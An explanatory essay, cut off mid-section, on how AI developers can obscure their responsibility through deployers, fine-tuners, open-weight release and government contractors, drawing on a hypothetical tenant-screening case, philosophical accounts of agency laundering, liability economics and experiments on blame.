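# Responsibility laundering through intermediaries in AI deployment

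## The routes from a developer to the people affected

Responsibility laundering is the use of an intermediary to obscure one's own part in an outcome and avoid accounting for it. The problem arises in artificial intelligence because the organisations that train models seldom deal with the people their models affect. They sell access to other firms, let customers retrain the models, publish them for anyone to download, or supply them to governments through contractors. When something goes wrong, they can answer that somebody else did the harm. That answer is sometimes right, but sometimes it hides a decision the developer made and could have made differently, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

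The developer is the organisation that trains a model and first makes it available. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model, or a product built on it, to use with real people or decisions. An intermediary is anyone between the developer and the people affected. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) draws much the same line between developers and deployers, and warns that the roles can merge. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which does research, provides models to other firms and runs its own chatbot. The paper's map, built from public documents, includes about 9,700 organisations, few of which can see much further along the chain than their own suppliers and customers.

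### A refused tenancy

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a software firm access to a language model, and the firm builds a tenant-screening tool on it. When a landlord uploads an application, the tool adds the applicant's credit file and a search of court records, and the model returns a score out of 100 with a few lines of reasons. One landlord uses the tool for a block of forty flats and rejects anyone who scores below 60. The landlord turns down an applicant with steady work and no history of eviction because she scores 41. The tool's search matches court records by name alone, and the model has treated a namesake's eviction case as hers.

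When she complains, the landlord replies that the software produced the score and that he cannot check it. The software firm replies that it only supplies a score, that the landlord makes the decision, and that a good model would have flagged a doubtful match. The developer replies that it does not let flats. Its terms, which the software firm accepted, require a competent person to review any such recommendation before anyone acts on it, but nobody carried out the review.

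All three replies may be true, and the applicant still has no flat and nobody who will put the mistake right.

Real terms of service contain a close counterpart to the developer's reply. A usage policy is a developer's list of permitted and forbidden uses, which binds customers through a contract or licence. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models lists approving, denying or ranking a rental application among its high-risk uses. A customer who uses Claude for this must tell the applicant that AI played a part and have the recommendation reviewed by a qualified person with authority to change it. The policy makes that reviewer responsible for the accuracy of the decision. It also lets the customer withhold the names of the model and its developer, so an applicant could receive every required disclosure and still not know which developer to write to.

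The developer decides how far such a policy reaches. In August 2025 Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see and exempted dealings between businesses. The requirements would arguably not have applied to a score that a software firm sent to a landlord. The current policy no longer includes that exemption.

### What the developer keeps after release

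The software firm in the example bought access to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud provider runs. The firm sends each rental application to those servers and receives a score back, so whoever runs them can log the traffic and cut it off. Brown rates the developer's control here as high because the developer can add technical restrictions to the legal ones and can monitor what customers do. Only the developer can correct a fault in the model itself, because the software firm has no access to the model's internals and may also lack the expertise.

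Anthropic reserves the right to warn a customer, slow or limit its use, or suspend or end its access, and runs safeguards that can block particular outputs as the model produces them. However, the developer cannot see what a customer does with an answer after it leaves the server. From its logs, the developer could tell that a model was scoring thousands of rental applications, but not whether the landlord read the model's reasons or looked only at the score.

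Because the developer controls the model, it can also alter a product it has never seen. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Supply Chains* that an update to an upstream model can break the products built on it or make them behave unexpectedly, and that the downstream firm may be unable to reverse the effect. An update could, for example, shift tenants' scores overnight even though the software firm had made no changes.

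Developers have less control over fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, when the buyer runs it. Suppose the software firm retrains the model on ten years of landlords' past decisions. If the retraining happens on the developer's servers, the developer can still inspect the training data, refuse the job and withdraw the result. If the software firm receives the model itself and runs the training, the developer loses most of these powers. Brown makes a similar distinction, arguing that a developer keeps some control when a buyer feeds its own data into a complete system, but has less knowledge and control when the buyer has direct access to the underlying model.

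Retraining also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a fault. Hopkins and colleagues contrast Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined, with a blended soup. More formally, they argue that different combinations of base model, data and retraining can produce final models that behave identically, so nobody can trace the behaviour to a single contributor. If the retrained tool marks down applicants from one neighbourhood, the cause may lie in the landlords' old decisions, in the base model, or in the way the two combined. Each firm can plausibly blame the other. The software firm needs to know how the developer trained and tested the base model, but the developer again decides whether to share that information.

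A developer that releases a model with open weights gives up nearly all control over it. Weights are the numbers that training sets inside a model, and whoever has them can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The software firm could download such a model and build the screening tool without the developer learning that the tool existed. A warning about a newly discovered fault may not reach the firm either, since, as Brown notes, it is hard to keep track of users who can download a model without notifying anyone. A licence can carry a usage policy, but the developer has to hear of a breach before it can sue. It can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one. The developer has most control before release, when it decides whether to release the weights, after what tests and on what terms.

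Government use through contractors can resemble ordinary API access or come close to an open release, depending on the deal. The best-documented arrangement appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit in which Anthropic challenged the US Department of War's decision to treat it as a supply-chain risk. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through partner platforms. Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it provides the model to the department or to a main contractor. After that, it cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic does not receive the scores and the tool cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot patch the model either, so to change it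 Anthropic must train a complete replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before the department uses it. The usage policy is therefore "a purely contractual limit".

Those facts come largely from Anthropic's declarations, which the government did not rebut in that court. An appeals court in Washington rejected the company's parallel challenge on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

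OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a deployment that runs only in the cloud, keeps OpenAI's own safety systems working and keeps OpenAI staff with security clearance involved. This is one party's account of its own contract, but if it is accurate, selling to a military does not always prevent a developer from seeing how its model is used. A civilian agency can also get a model through the ordinary commercial route. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the standard commercial Claude in 2025, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners changed the set-up.

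| Route | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can refuse | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API customer | Requests and answers, if it keeps and reads logs; not what the deployer does with them | The model and its safeguards | Customers, uses and single requests | Access, at any time |
| Fine-tuner | Training data and requests if it hosts the model; little if the buyer holds a copy | The base model; not the buyer's data or aims | The sale or the training job | Access if it hosts the model; otherwise only future supply |
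| Open weights | Only what users or the press report | Later versions | Release itself; afterwards almost nothing | Nothing already downloaded |
| Government through a contractor (Claude Gov) | Feedback from the customer; no prompts | Nothing in place; it can offer a new model for testing | Contract terms, before signing | Future models; not the deployed one |

### Who checks and who pays

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which come from banking, require a firm to verify who a customer is, judge the risk the customer poses, monitor the account and act on warning signs. Under such rules, the developer in the tenancy case would have to find out before opening the account that the software firm planned to screen tenants. It might ask how the tool allows for human review, and ask again when it saw in the logs that a firm with three employees was generating ten thousand scores a day. These checks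 depend on the customer having an account, and people can download open weights without ever becoming customers.

If the applicant sues and wins, the rule on liability decides how much of her award she collects. Suppose a court sets her loss at $10,000 and finds the landlord 50 per cent at fault, the software firm 30 per cent and the developer 20 per cent, but the software firm is bankrupt. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, so she collects $5,000 from the landlord and $2,000 from the developer and loses the remaining $3,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $10,000 from any one of them, and she will choose the developer because it has the most money. The developer may then pursue the others for their shares, but it now bears the risk that one of them cannot pay. Developers have a financial reason to prefer several liability, but they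 also have a fair objection to the alternative, since a party with a fifth of the fault may end up paying the whole award. Both rules apply only to parties at fault, and it is often harder to settle whether the developer is one of them.

An indemnity is a contract term in which one firm agrees to cover another's losses from legal claims. If the software firm had indemnified the developer and stayed solvent, the developer could pay the applicant its $2,000 and then reclaim the money. The indemnity would not change her claim, because she signed neither contract. Brown observes that blame within a supply chain depends on such agreements as well as on technical analysis, and that small deployers often have little power to negotiate with large suppliers. An indemnity may therefore reflect which firm had more bargaining power, which is a poor guide to who could have prevented the harm.

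### Facts and choices in a disavowal

A disavowal is a statement or contract term in which a developer declares that it is not responsible for a downstream use. The developer might write to the refused applicant, "We could not have known that the eviction case was someone else's." This is true, because the request contained a name and nothing to tell two people apart. The developer might also write, "We could not have known that anyone was ranking tenants with our model." But the requests that passed through its servers made their purpose clear. If the developer kept no logs, or never looked at them, this second statement is true only because of the developer's own choices.

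The developer may have had good reasons not to read the rental applications, since they contain credit files and addresses that many people would rather keep from an AI company. But if privacy was the reason, it would be more honest to give the applicant that reason, which she can contest, than to say only "we could not know."

Once strangers have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot stop them from misusing the model, but before the release it could have kept the weights. Its inability to act now therefore does not settle whether the release was reasonable. This does not make the developer responsible for everything that anyone does with every copy, because open release has real benefits and some misuse is impossible to foresee. Similarly, a developer that supplies a model for a military network may be unable to see how soldiers use it, but it agreed to supply the model on those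 terms.

Contract terms need the same scrutiny, because a clause's wording does not show whether it conceals a choice the developer made. A clause that makes the landlord review each score can be a sensible division of labour, because the landlord can telephone the applicant and the developer cannot. The same clause conceals a choice if the developer's sales staff have pitched the model as a way to screen tenants without staff.

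That requires several other kinds of evidence. Ethics and economics can supply a standard for when it is wrong to pass responsibility on, but not a measure of how often firms fall short of it. Experiments can test whether people blame a company less when it acts through someone else. Interviews with engineers, read alongside developers' published terms, can show what developers think they owe and what they put in writing. The best evidence of their conduct is the record of when they have cut off customers or pursued people who modified their models. Banks have checked their customers for decades, so their experience bears on whether know-your-customer (KYC) duties would work for AI and what they would cost. The dispute over Claude offers a single, unusually well-documented test of whether a usage policy can constrain a powerful customer. Judges have long had to decide when suppliers of other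 products are responsible for a buyer's misuse, and their rulings indicate which excuses survive scrutiny in court. Statutes on AI, most of them recent, set out how legislatures have divided duties between developer and deployer, though it will take years of enforcement to learn whether that division holds up.

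## When passing responsibility on is wrong, in ethics and economics

A developer that leaves a task to a better-placed firm usually does nothing wrong. Philosophers and economists use different tests for when such a handover becomes objectionable, and a developer can pass one test but fail the other. Philosophers ask whether a party still answers for its own part in the result, while economists ask whether the people who could prevent the harm still have a reason to do so.

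### The chair and the committee

The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) give the most exact definition in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. They start with the conditions for responsibility, using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. The captain has role responsibility, because keeping the ship safe is a captain's job. The captain has causal responsibility, because nobody could explain the wreck without mentioning the drinking. The captain also has capacity responsibility, unless illness or a lack of information kept the captain from grasping the relevant facts. Someone who meets all three conditions is morally responsible, which on their view means others may fairly demand that person's reasons.

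Laundering interferes with that demand. On their definition, an agent launders its agency when five things are true:

1. The agent is morally responsible for some domain, such as a curriculum or a company's advertising.
2. It gives another person, organisation or process a causal part in that domain.
3. It credits this intermediary, openly or by implication, with morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
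4. Through the second and third steps, it obscures how far its own actions caused the result.
5. Because of that, it fails to account adequately for events that fall under its responsibility.

In their first case, a department chair controls the curriculum and wants to get rid of phlogiston studies, which teaches a long-abandoned theory of fire. The chair could cancel the courses, but would then have to face the colleagues who teach them. So the chair appoints a committee of people who already want the subject gone, and tells the angry colleagues that the committee decided. All five conditions hold. When the colleagues ask for reasons, they hear why the chair set up a committee, but the chair's real reasons were about getting rid of the subject.

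The second chair also thinks the subject should go, and knows that any full committee would vote against it because phlogiston has so few defenders. But this chair delegates because they believe departments should govern themselves democratically. The first three conditions still hold. The fourth plausibly does too, since colleagues may overlook the chair's part in putting the subject up for review. The fifth does not, because the chair only has to explain handing over the decision, and can do so truthfully.

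Both chairs could predict the verdict, so foreseeing what an intermediary will do does not by itself make someone a launderer. The two cases differ in whether the explanation given is the real one. The fifth condition is therefore the most important and also the hardest to check, since the two committees might look identical from outside. A suspicious colleague would want to know how the chair picked the members.

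Outsiders often cannot know a company's private motives, so Rubel and colleagues judge companies by what they built and what they said about it. In 2017, ProPublica reporters found that Facebook's automated system let them aim advertisements at users who had listed antisemitic interests, and suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. A Facebook executive replied that the company "never intended or anticipated" such a use. The philosophers accept that this was no doubt true but still call it laundering, because Facebook had chosen to let software generate the categories with very little supervision and needed to explain that choice.

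They conclude that Uber, the ride-hailing company, launders responsibility in one practice but not in another. Its app reminds drivers that they are close to an earnings goal, which keeps them on the road, but Uber does this openly, so it does not count as laundering. The app also tells drivers when to expect higher "surge" fares. Drivers who respond add to the supply of cars and can make the surge disappear. Uber's founder said that the market set the price, leaving out Uber's part in bringing the drivers there. Readers may disagree about how much either company owed its users, but the definition does separate two practices that look much alike. It also seems to cover firms that launder without meaning to, though that question is left partly open.

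### Two developers

Suppose a developer's terms forbid tenant screening, but its sales staff court firms whose only product is a tenant-screening tool, and nobody at the company looks at the logs.

This developer's domain covers whom it sells to and what it does about uses it has forbidden, but not the letting of flats. It could hardly deny responsibility for that domain, having written the rules itself. The sale gives the software firm a causal role in what follows, and the developer implicitly vouches for the firm by accepting its promise to obey the terms. The ban makes the screening look like something a customer did without the developer's knowledge, although the sale made no sense unless the firm was going to screen tenants. When the refused applicant asks why the model was ranking tenants, the developer quotes the ban. This answer describes its terms accurately but explains nothing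 about its sales, so all five conditions hold.

A second developer permits tenant screening. It warns customers and the public that the model can confuse people who share a name, checks a sample of the traffic, and answers when asked what it knew. The first three conditions still hold, because it too relies on the software firm and credits the firm with properly reviewing each score. The fourth may hold in part, since an applicant will naturally think of the landlord first. But this developer explains its own decisions, so it does not meet the fifth condition and is not laundering responsibility. Rubel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a Wisconsin case in which a judge consulted a risk score before sentencing a man named Loomis. The state's supreme court required judges to support any use of such scores with independent reasons, so they could not shift responsibility for their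 decisions to the software.

The second developer may still be at fault. If it knew about the confusion of names and could easily have fixed it, an honest letter to the applicant does not excuse the delay. The first developer would be laundering even if the eviction had really been the applicant's and the landlord had been right to refuse her, because laundering is a failure to answer for one's conduct, whether or not that conduct did any damage.

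Accountability also requires someone with the standing to ask questions. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, a person or body that can question the actor, judge the answers and perhaps impose a penalty. The second developer cannot reasonably open a customer's files to every stranger, but it could open them to a court or a regulator. Where no such body exists, the developer can stop answering questions whenever it chooses.

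### The toolmaker's objection

Developers can object that this asks too much of them. A firm that makes hammers is not responsible for every use of them, and a language model has far more uses than a hammer.

The principle behind this objection is that responsibility follows control, as the computer scientist Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A maker transfers control of a machine to its operator by explaining in the instructions what to expect from it. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is to blame, because the common understanding of candles gave the user no reason to expect that.

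On this reasoning, the objection protects a developer only to the extent that the developer has given up control. The hammer maker keeps no connection to the hammer, but a developer that sells access through an API keeps some control. The objection applies better to open-weight models, at least for what happens after release.

A developer may add that it did not know about the screening, or that the software firm would otherwise have bought a competitor's model. The political theorist Dennis Thompson answers both excuses in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). He argues that ignorance excuses someone only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and that an executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable. So the developer need not have foreseen that this applicant would be confused with her namesake, only that a search by name alone would sometimes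 find the wrong person. If the excuse about competitors works for one seller, it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson was writing about officials within organisations, but the argument seems to apply equally well to rival firms in a market.

The law can give firms a reason not to monitor their AI systems closely. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe that a firm that monitors thoroughly produces evidence against itself and acquires a duty to intervene, while a firm that barely monitors can plausibly claim that it did not know. They are writing about regulated businesses that use AI, but a developer deciding whether to read its logs faces much the same choice.

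The toolmaker's objection still has some force. Reed and colleagues point out that developers understand the limits of their models but not how customers will use them, while users are in the opposite position. Reed and colleagues would leave the main responsibility with the regulated business and extend some of it to the others, according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That seems the right way to treat the objection, which narrows what the developer has to answer for. The developer need not justify the landlord's refusal, but it does have to explain how it tested the model, what it warned customers about, whom it sold to and what it did when it noticed problems.

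### Many hands, gaps and crumple zones

Responsibility can also be lost when nobody is hiding anything. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996, and Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues have since extended it to machine learning. There, harm can arise in the gap between a model's general design and a buyer's specific use of it. They think the model's creator may deserve some of the blame if it never made clear what the model was for.

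The landlord, the software firm and the developer could all have acted in good faith and still have created this confusion about who is responsible. A launderer exploits it by blaming the many others involved. Cooper and colleagues are fairly hopeful that engineers can learn to trace such harms to their source, whereas Hopkins and colleagues doubt that a finished model would reveal who caused what. Both could be right, since records made during development may show what the finished model does not. Thompson suggests describing the failure more narrowly. Perhaps nobody in particular is responsible for "a refused tenancy", but somebody decided that the tool would match court records by name alone. In the longer term, he proposes appointing overseers in advance whose duty is to find and correct such weaknesses in an organisation's design, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the weaknesses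 remain.

Matthias's own concern is the responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control. He imagines a lift system that learns from traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer, which could neither predict nor prevent this behaviour because the system had changed its own settings while running. In a footnote, however, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

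That footnote is a significant concession. Rubel and colleagues make the same point about another of his examples, a robot toy that learns to run and injures a child. Even if nobody could predict the collision, they argue, somebody decided to sell the toy without finding out whether it could knock over a toddler. They add that a manufacturer that claims a responsibility gap to avoid discussing that decision is laundering its agency. Likewise, nobody could have predicted that the model would give this applicant a score of 41, but the developer and the software firm could both have predicted that it would sometimes confuse two people with the same name.

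In a moral crumple zone, by contrast, someone does get blamed, but it is the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash and applies it to people who are blamed for failures in systems they barely controlled. Its first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in a crucial tank, so the operators judged the level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error and paid much less attention to the design of the control room or to managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

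The qualified reviewer in a developer's terms of service could end up in the same position. A letting clerk who must approve four hundred scores by Friday, without seeing the court records behind them, is responsible for the scores but has no means of checking them properly. Elish notes that crumple zones can form by accident, so finding one does not prove that anyone was laundering responsibility. The case against the developer is much stronger if it knew that reviewers had no time to check the scores but kept citing their review as the safeguard.

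### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists look for the legal rule that minimizes the total cost of accidents, which is the harm plus the money people spend preventing it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi is known for arguing that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent it at the least expense. Cooper and colleagues come close to this view when they recommend strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for whoever is best placed to prevent harms to which many people contribute.

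Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in a given year that the screening tool will confuse namesakes and cost thousands of tenants a total of $10 million. The developer could spend $20,000 on a filter that stops the model from scoring an application when a court record matches on name alone. This would cut the chance of the loss by 60 per cent. The software firm, as deployer, could spend $10,000 on checking doubtful matches against dates of birth, which would halve whatever chance remained.

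| Precautions | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Developer's filter only | 0.4% | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Deployer's check only | 0.5% | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Both | 0.2% | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |

The best result requires both precautions. Either party acting alone would bring the total down to $60,000, so neither is the single cheapest cost avoider. A rule that puts the whole loss on one party works fully only if that party can pay the other to help.

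Two firms with enough money can arrange this. If the deployer is strictly liable and can pay the full $10 million, it will make the check, which saves it $50,000. It will then pay up to $30,000 extra for a model with the filter, because the filter would reduce its expected bill from $50,000 to $20,000. If the developer is liable instead, it will install the filter and can profitably pay the deployer $10,000 for a check that saves the developer $20,000. The total is $50,000 either way. Under these conditions, a disavowal or an indemnity changes which firm pays but does not make tenants less safe, so an economist would not object to it.

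The arrangement fails when the liable party cannot pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they may do. If the deployer alone is strictly liable and has $1 million, it can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay only $10,000, a tenth of the expected harm. The check costs $10,000 but would save the deployer only $5,000, so it skips the check. It would value the developer's filter at only $6,000, so the developer has no reason to build one. The tenants bear the other $90,000 of expected loss.

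The deployer would need more than $2 million in assets for the check to pay for itself. If the developer had already installed the filter, the figure would rise to $5 million, because the check would then remove a smaller risk. A negligence rule, under which the deployer pays only if it was careless, gives it a stronger incentive to check. Making the check would then free it from liability and save it the whole $10,000, so a firm with exactly $1 million would break even, and a poorer one would still skip the check.

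The deployer's lack of money even gives it an advantage over solvent rivals. A rival that makes the check bears $60,000 in precautions and expected liability, while the poorer firm bears $10,000, so the rival has to charge more. Hay and Spier (2003), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, find the same pattern in a general model of products whose users injure third parties. If only the users are liable and they cannot pay, they take too little care, manufacturers include too few safety features, and people use the product too much.

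Some firms organize themselves so that anyone who wins a claim against them can collect little. In 1990, when it became clear that a new American law would in effect lift the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, shippers and cargo owners began looking for ways to reduce their exposure. An AI developer that sold only through resellers with little money would gain similar protection wherever the law held only the reseller liable, even if the developer had not intended this.

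### When contracts help

The developer and the deployer cannot be expected to fix this by contract while the law makes the deployer alone liable for the whole loss and the deployer has only $1 million. Together they would save $5,000 from the check or $6,000 from the filter, less than either precaution costs, so they have nothing to gain by agreeing on one. Most of the benefit would go to the tenants, who are not parties to the contract. An indemnity from the deployer would not help either, because the deployer could pay the developer at most the same $1 million.

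Hay and Spier propose "residual-manufacturer liability", under which the user pays first and the manufacturer makes up the shortfall. In the example, the deployer would pay $1 million and the developer $9 million. The filter would then save the developer $54,000, well above its cost. With the filter in place, the check would save the deployer only $2,000 but the developer $18,000, so the developer would gain by paying for the check or making it a condition of access. Because a solvent party now bears most of the loss, the contract can bring the total down to $50,000. A developer that owed no more than a fixed fifth of the loss would leave the filter out, because the filter would save it only $12,000. The result therefore depends heavily on how legislatures apportion liability.

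The bargain also depends on whether the developer can tell that the deployer makes the check. If the deployer has to include a date of birth in every request, the developer can see it in the traffic. But if a clerk is supposed to telephone the courthouse, the developer has to rely on the deployer's word, and the deployer would do better to take the money and skip the call. A clause requiring human review has the same weakness unless somebody audits the reviewers.

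Hay and Spier find that residual liability can distort how much of the product people buy when the customers who value it most are also more, or less, likely than others to do harm. It can also distort the product's safety when some customers are much richer than others. In both situations, liability for users alone may work better. But *Probing the case for manufacturer liability for harms caused by judgment-proof consumers* (Friehe, Rössler and Schulte, 2023) models a monopolist and finds that residual liability does better than user-only liability if the firm can observe each customer's type. A developer that knows its customers could charge the risky ones more or turn them away. One that sells to anybody with a credit card would have to spread the cost over all its customers, including careful firms.

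Lawmakers could instead require deployers to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance. If the software firm had to insure itself for the full $10 million, a fair premium would be $100,000 without the check and $50,000 with it. The firm would then make the check, but only if the insurer could see whether it had. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe the care a firm takes and weakens them when they cannot. He also warns that such requirements may keep out some poorer firms that it would be better to let in.

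Lawsuits are expensive too. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) report that moving one dollar to the victim of a product accident costs, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. If every loss in the example were compensated, these expenses would add at least $40,000 when only the developer's filter is in place. That would bring the total to at least $100,000, no better than having no precautions and no lawsuits. With both precautions the total would be at least $70,000, so liability would still be worth having. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability is often not worth its cost where market forces and regulation are fairly strong. But they consider harm to a manufacturer's own customers, who can shop elsewhere. A tenant does not choose the landlord's software, so the market protects her much less.

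All these calculations assume that the victim sues. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers whom victims are reluctant to sue. A rich developer might be liable for the whole $10 million but be identified by only one victim in ten. It would then expect to pay $10,000, the same as the deployer with $1 million, and would have just as little reason to install the filter. It would be better off than the poor deployer in one respect, because being hard to identify also protects a firm against small claims, such as one over a single refused flat, while having few assets protects it only against large ones. A developer that launders its agency successfully can therefore weaken its own incentive to take care, however much money it has.

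An arrangement can still meet one standard and fail the other. A developer might answer every question candidly while selling to deployers that could never compensate anyone. It would not be laundering responsibility, but its customers would skip their checks and the people they harmed would go unpaid. Another developer might refuse to answer any rental applicant's questions while a well-funded deployer made all the right checks and paid every claim. Applicants would be as safe as anyone could reasonably make them, but the developer would still owe them an explanation.

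The figures in the example are invented, and modest changes to them would reverse the advice. If the filter cost $35,000, the check alone would give the lowest total, and the developer could reasonably leave prevention to a solvent deployer. The right rule for real products depends on what filters and checks cost, how much money deployers have and how well developers can verify what their customers do. The firms hold most of that information. The fifth condition depends on other facts, such as what the sales staff promised and how the company replied when asked. Laundering is tempting only if it works, and it takes experiments to find out whether people blame a company less when it acts through someone else.

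## Experiments on blame and intermediaries

Experiments mostly confirm that people blame a wrongdoer less when an intermediary carries out the last step. How much less depends on whether the intermediary had a choice, what the wrongdoer knew, and whether people judge the case alone or alongside another.

### A game with a delegate

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had students in Zurich divide 20 points within groups of four. The first player could choose a fair split, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave 9 points each to the first and second players and 1 point each to two receivers. The first player could also delegate the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. Both players earned the same under either split, and the second player had no special knowledge or skill, so the usual business reasons for delegating were absent.

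Afterwards one receiver, picked at random, could give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players, in any combination. Bartling and Fischbacher treat these deductions as a measure of blame. The receivers decided what they would do in each possible situation before they knew what the others had chosen. A point was worth about $2.40, so the harshest penalty was roughly $17.

The researchers ran the game with and without delegation, and with and without punishment. They also ran three variations on the full game. In one, the first player could hand the choice to a computerized die, which had a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair split. In another, the first player could choose the fair split or delegate, but could not choose the unfair split directly. In the third, the students played ten rounds in changing groups.

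| Version | Who made the unfair choice | Points the first player lost | Points the second player lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full game | First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Full game | Delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Die instead of delegate | First player | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die instead of delegate | Die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| First player can only be fair or delegate | Delegate | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| Ten rounds | First player | 3.43 | 0.50 |
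| Ten rounds | Delegate | 0.86 | 3.09 |

In the full game, first players who chose the unfair split lost 4.27 points on average. Those who delegated lost 1.31 when the delegate was unfair and 0.24 when the delegate was fair. Delegating did not remove all the blame, since 1.31 points is significantly more than the 0.75 that second players lost when they had no say. Bartling and Fischbacher point out that a first player who delegates has passed up the chance to guarantee a fair result. The same criticism applies to a developer that could have refused a sale.

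The students seem to have anticipated this advantage. When nobody could punish, 17 per cent of first players (6 of 35) delegated, compared with 56 per cent (20 of 36) when receivers could punish. The share who chose the unfair split themselves fell from 66 to 17 per cent. Delegating also earned first players the most, an expected 5.93 points after punishment, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split themselves and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Over ten rounds, delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first half to 66 per cent in the second, and receivers did not learn to punish it more.

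This is good evidence that avoiding blame can be a reason to delegate, since the threat of punishment was the only thing that changed. It cannot show how often companies delegate for this reason, and they usually have several others.

Rolling a die protected first players less than delegating to a person did. Those who rolled it and got the unfair split lost 2.98 points, more than twice what they lost when a human delegate chose that split, but less than when they chose it themselves.

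### How much the first player added

To explain these patterns, Bartling and Fischbacher propose a simple measure of responsibility. An observer's beliefs about how people usually play imply some chance of an unfair result before anyone has moved. Each player's move can raise that chance, which reaches 100 per cent when the unfair result happens. A player's responsibility is their share of all the increases caused by people rather than by a die. If the result is fair, nobody is responsible.

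The version in which the first player can only be fair or delegate is closest to a developer's position, because a developer that sells to landlords' suppliers does not rent out flats itself. Let *d* be the chance that a first player delegates and *b* the chance that a delegate is unfair.

1. Before anyone moves, the chance of an unfair split is *db*.
2. When the first player delegates, the chance rises to *b*, an increase of *b* − *db*.
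3. When the delegate chooses the unfair split, it rises to 1, an increase of 1 − *b*.
4. The two increases add up to 1 − *db*, so the first player's share is (*b* − *db*) / (1 − *db*).

Suppose half of first players delegate, so *d* is 0.5. If one delegate in ten is unfair, the first player's share is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5 per cent. If nine in ten are unfair, it is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82 per cent, even though the delegate has done the same thing in both cases.

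These two figures are an illustration, not a finding about AI, and the experiment never included delegates who were unfair nine times in ten. But the arithmetic shows why it matters whether misuse is predictable. If a developer sells to a type of customer that nearly always obeys the terms, a breach is mostly the customer's doing, but it is mostly due to the sale if that type of customer nearly always breaks them.

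Under the formula, the first player's share shrinks as delegation becomes more common, because the observer already expected the player to delegate. With *b* at 0.9, raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the share from 82 to 47 per cent, and if everybody delegates it falls to zero. This may describe how people get used to a practice, but as a moral rule it would again allow the excuse that a competitor would have made the sale anyway.

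The measure described the students' behaviour better than the alternatives did. On its own, it accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in punishment, compared with 21 per cent for a measure based on how unequal the result was, 29 per cent for one based on how unkind the player's action was, and 37 per cent for those two multiplied together.

The measure still underestimated first players' share of the punishment. Based on the beliefs of a separate group of students, it assigned only about 2 per cent of the responsibility to a first player who delegated in the full game, because most of that group expected delegates to be about as fair as first players. Receivers took about a quarter of their deductions from the first player. In the fair-or-delegate version, the measure assigned 20 per cent, and the actual share was 35 per cent. Receivers evidently punished first players for more than the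 extra risk they had created.

### Intermediaries with nothing to decide

Delegates in the Zurich game had a real choice, but many business intermediaries who have little or no choice also shield the people who use them from some of the blame.

In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011), the first player could split $10 with a receiver or sell the right to do so to an intermediary, who had to buy it at whatever price the first player set. A fourth player then decided how much money to take away from the first player, and could not punish anyone else. If the first player sold the right for $10, nothing was left to share, so the first player had $10 and the receiver had nothing, just as if the first player had kept all the money.

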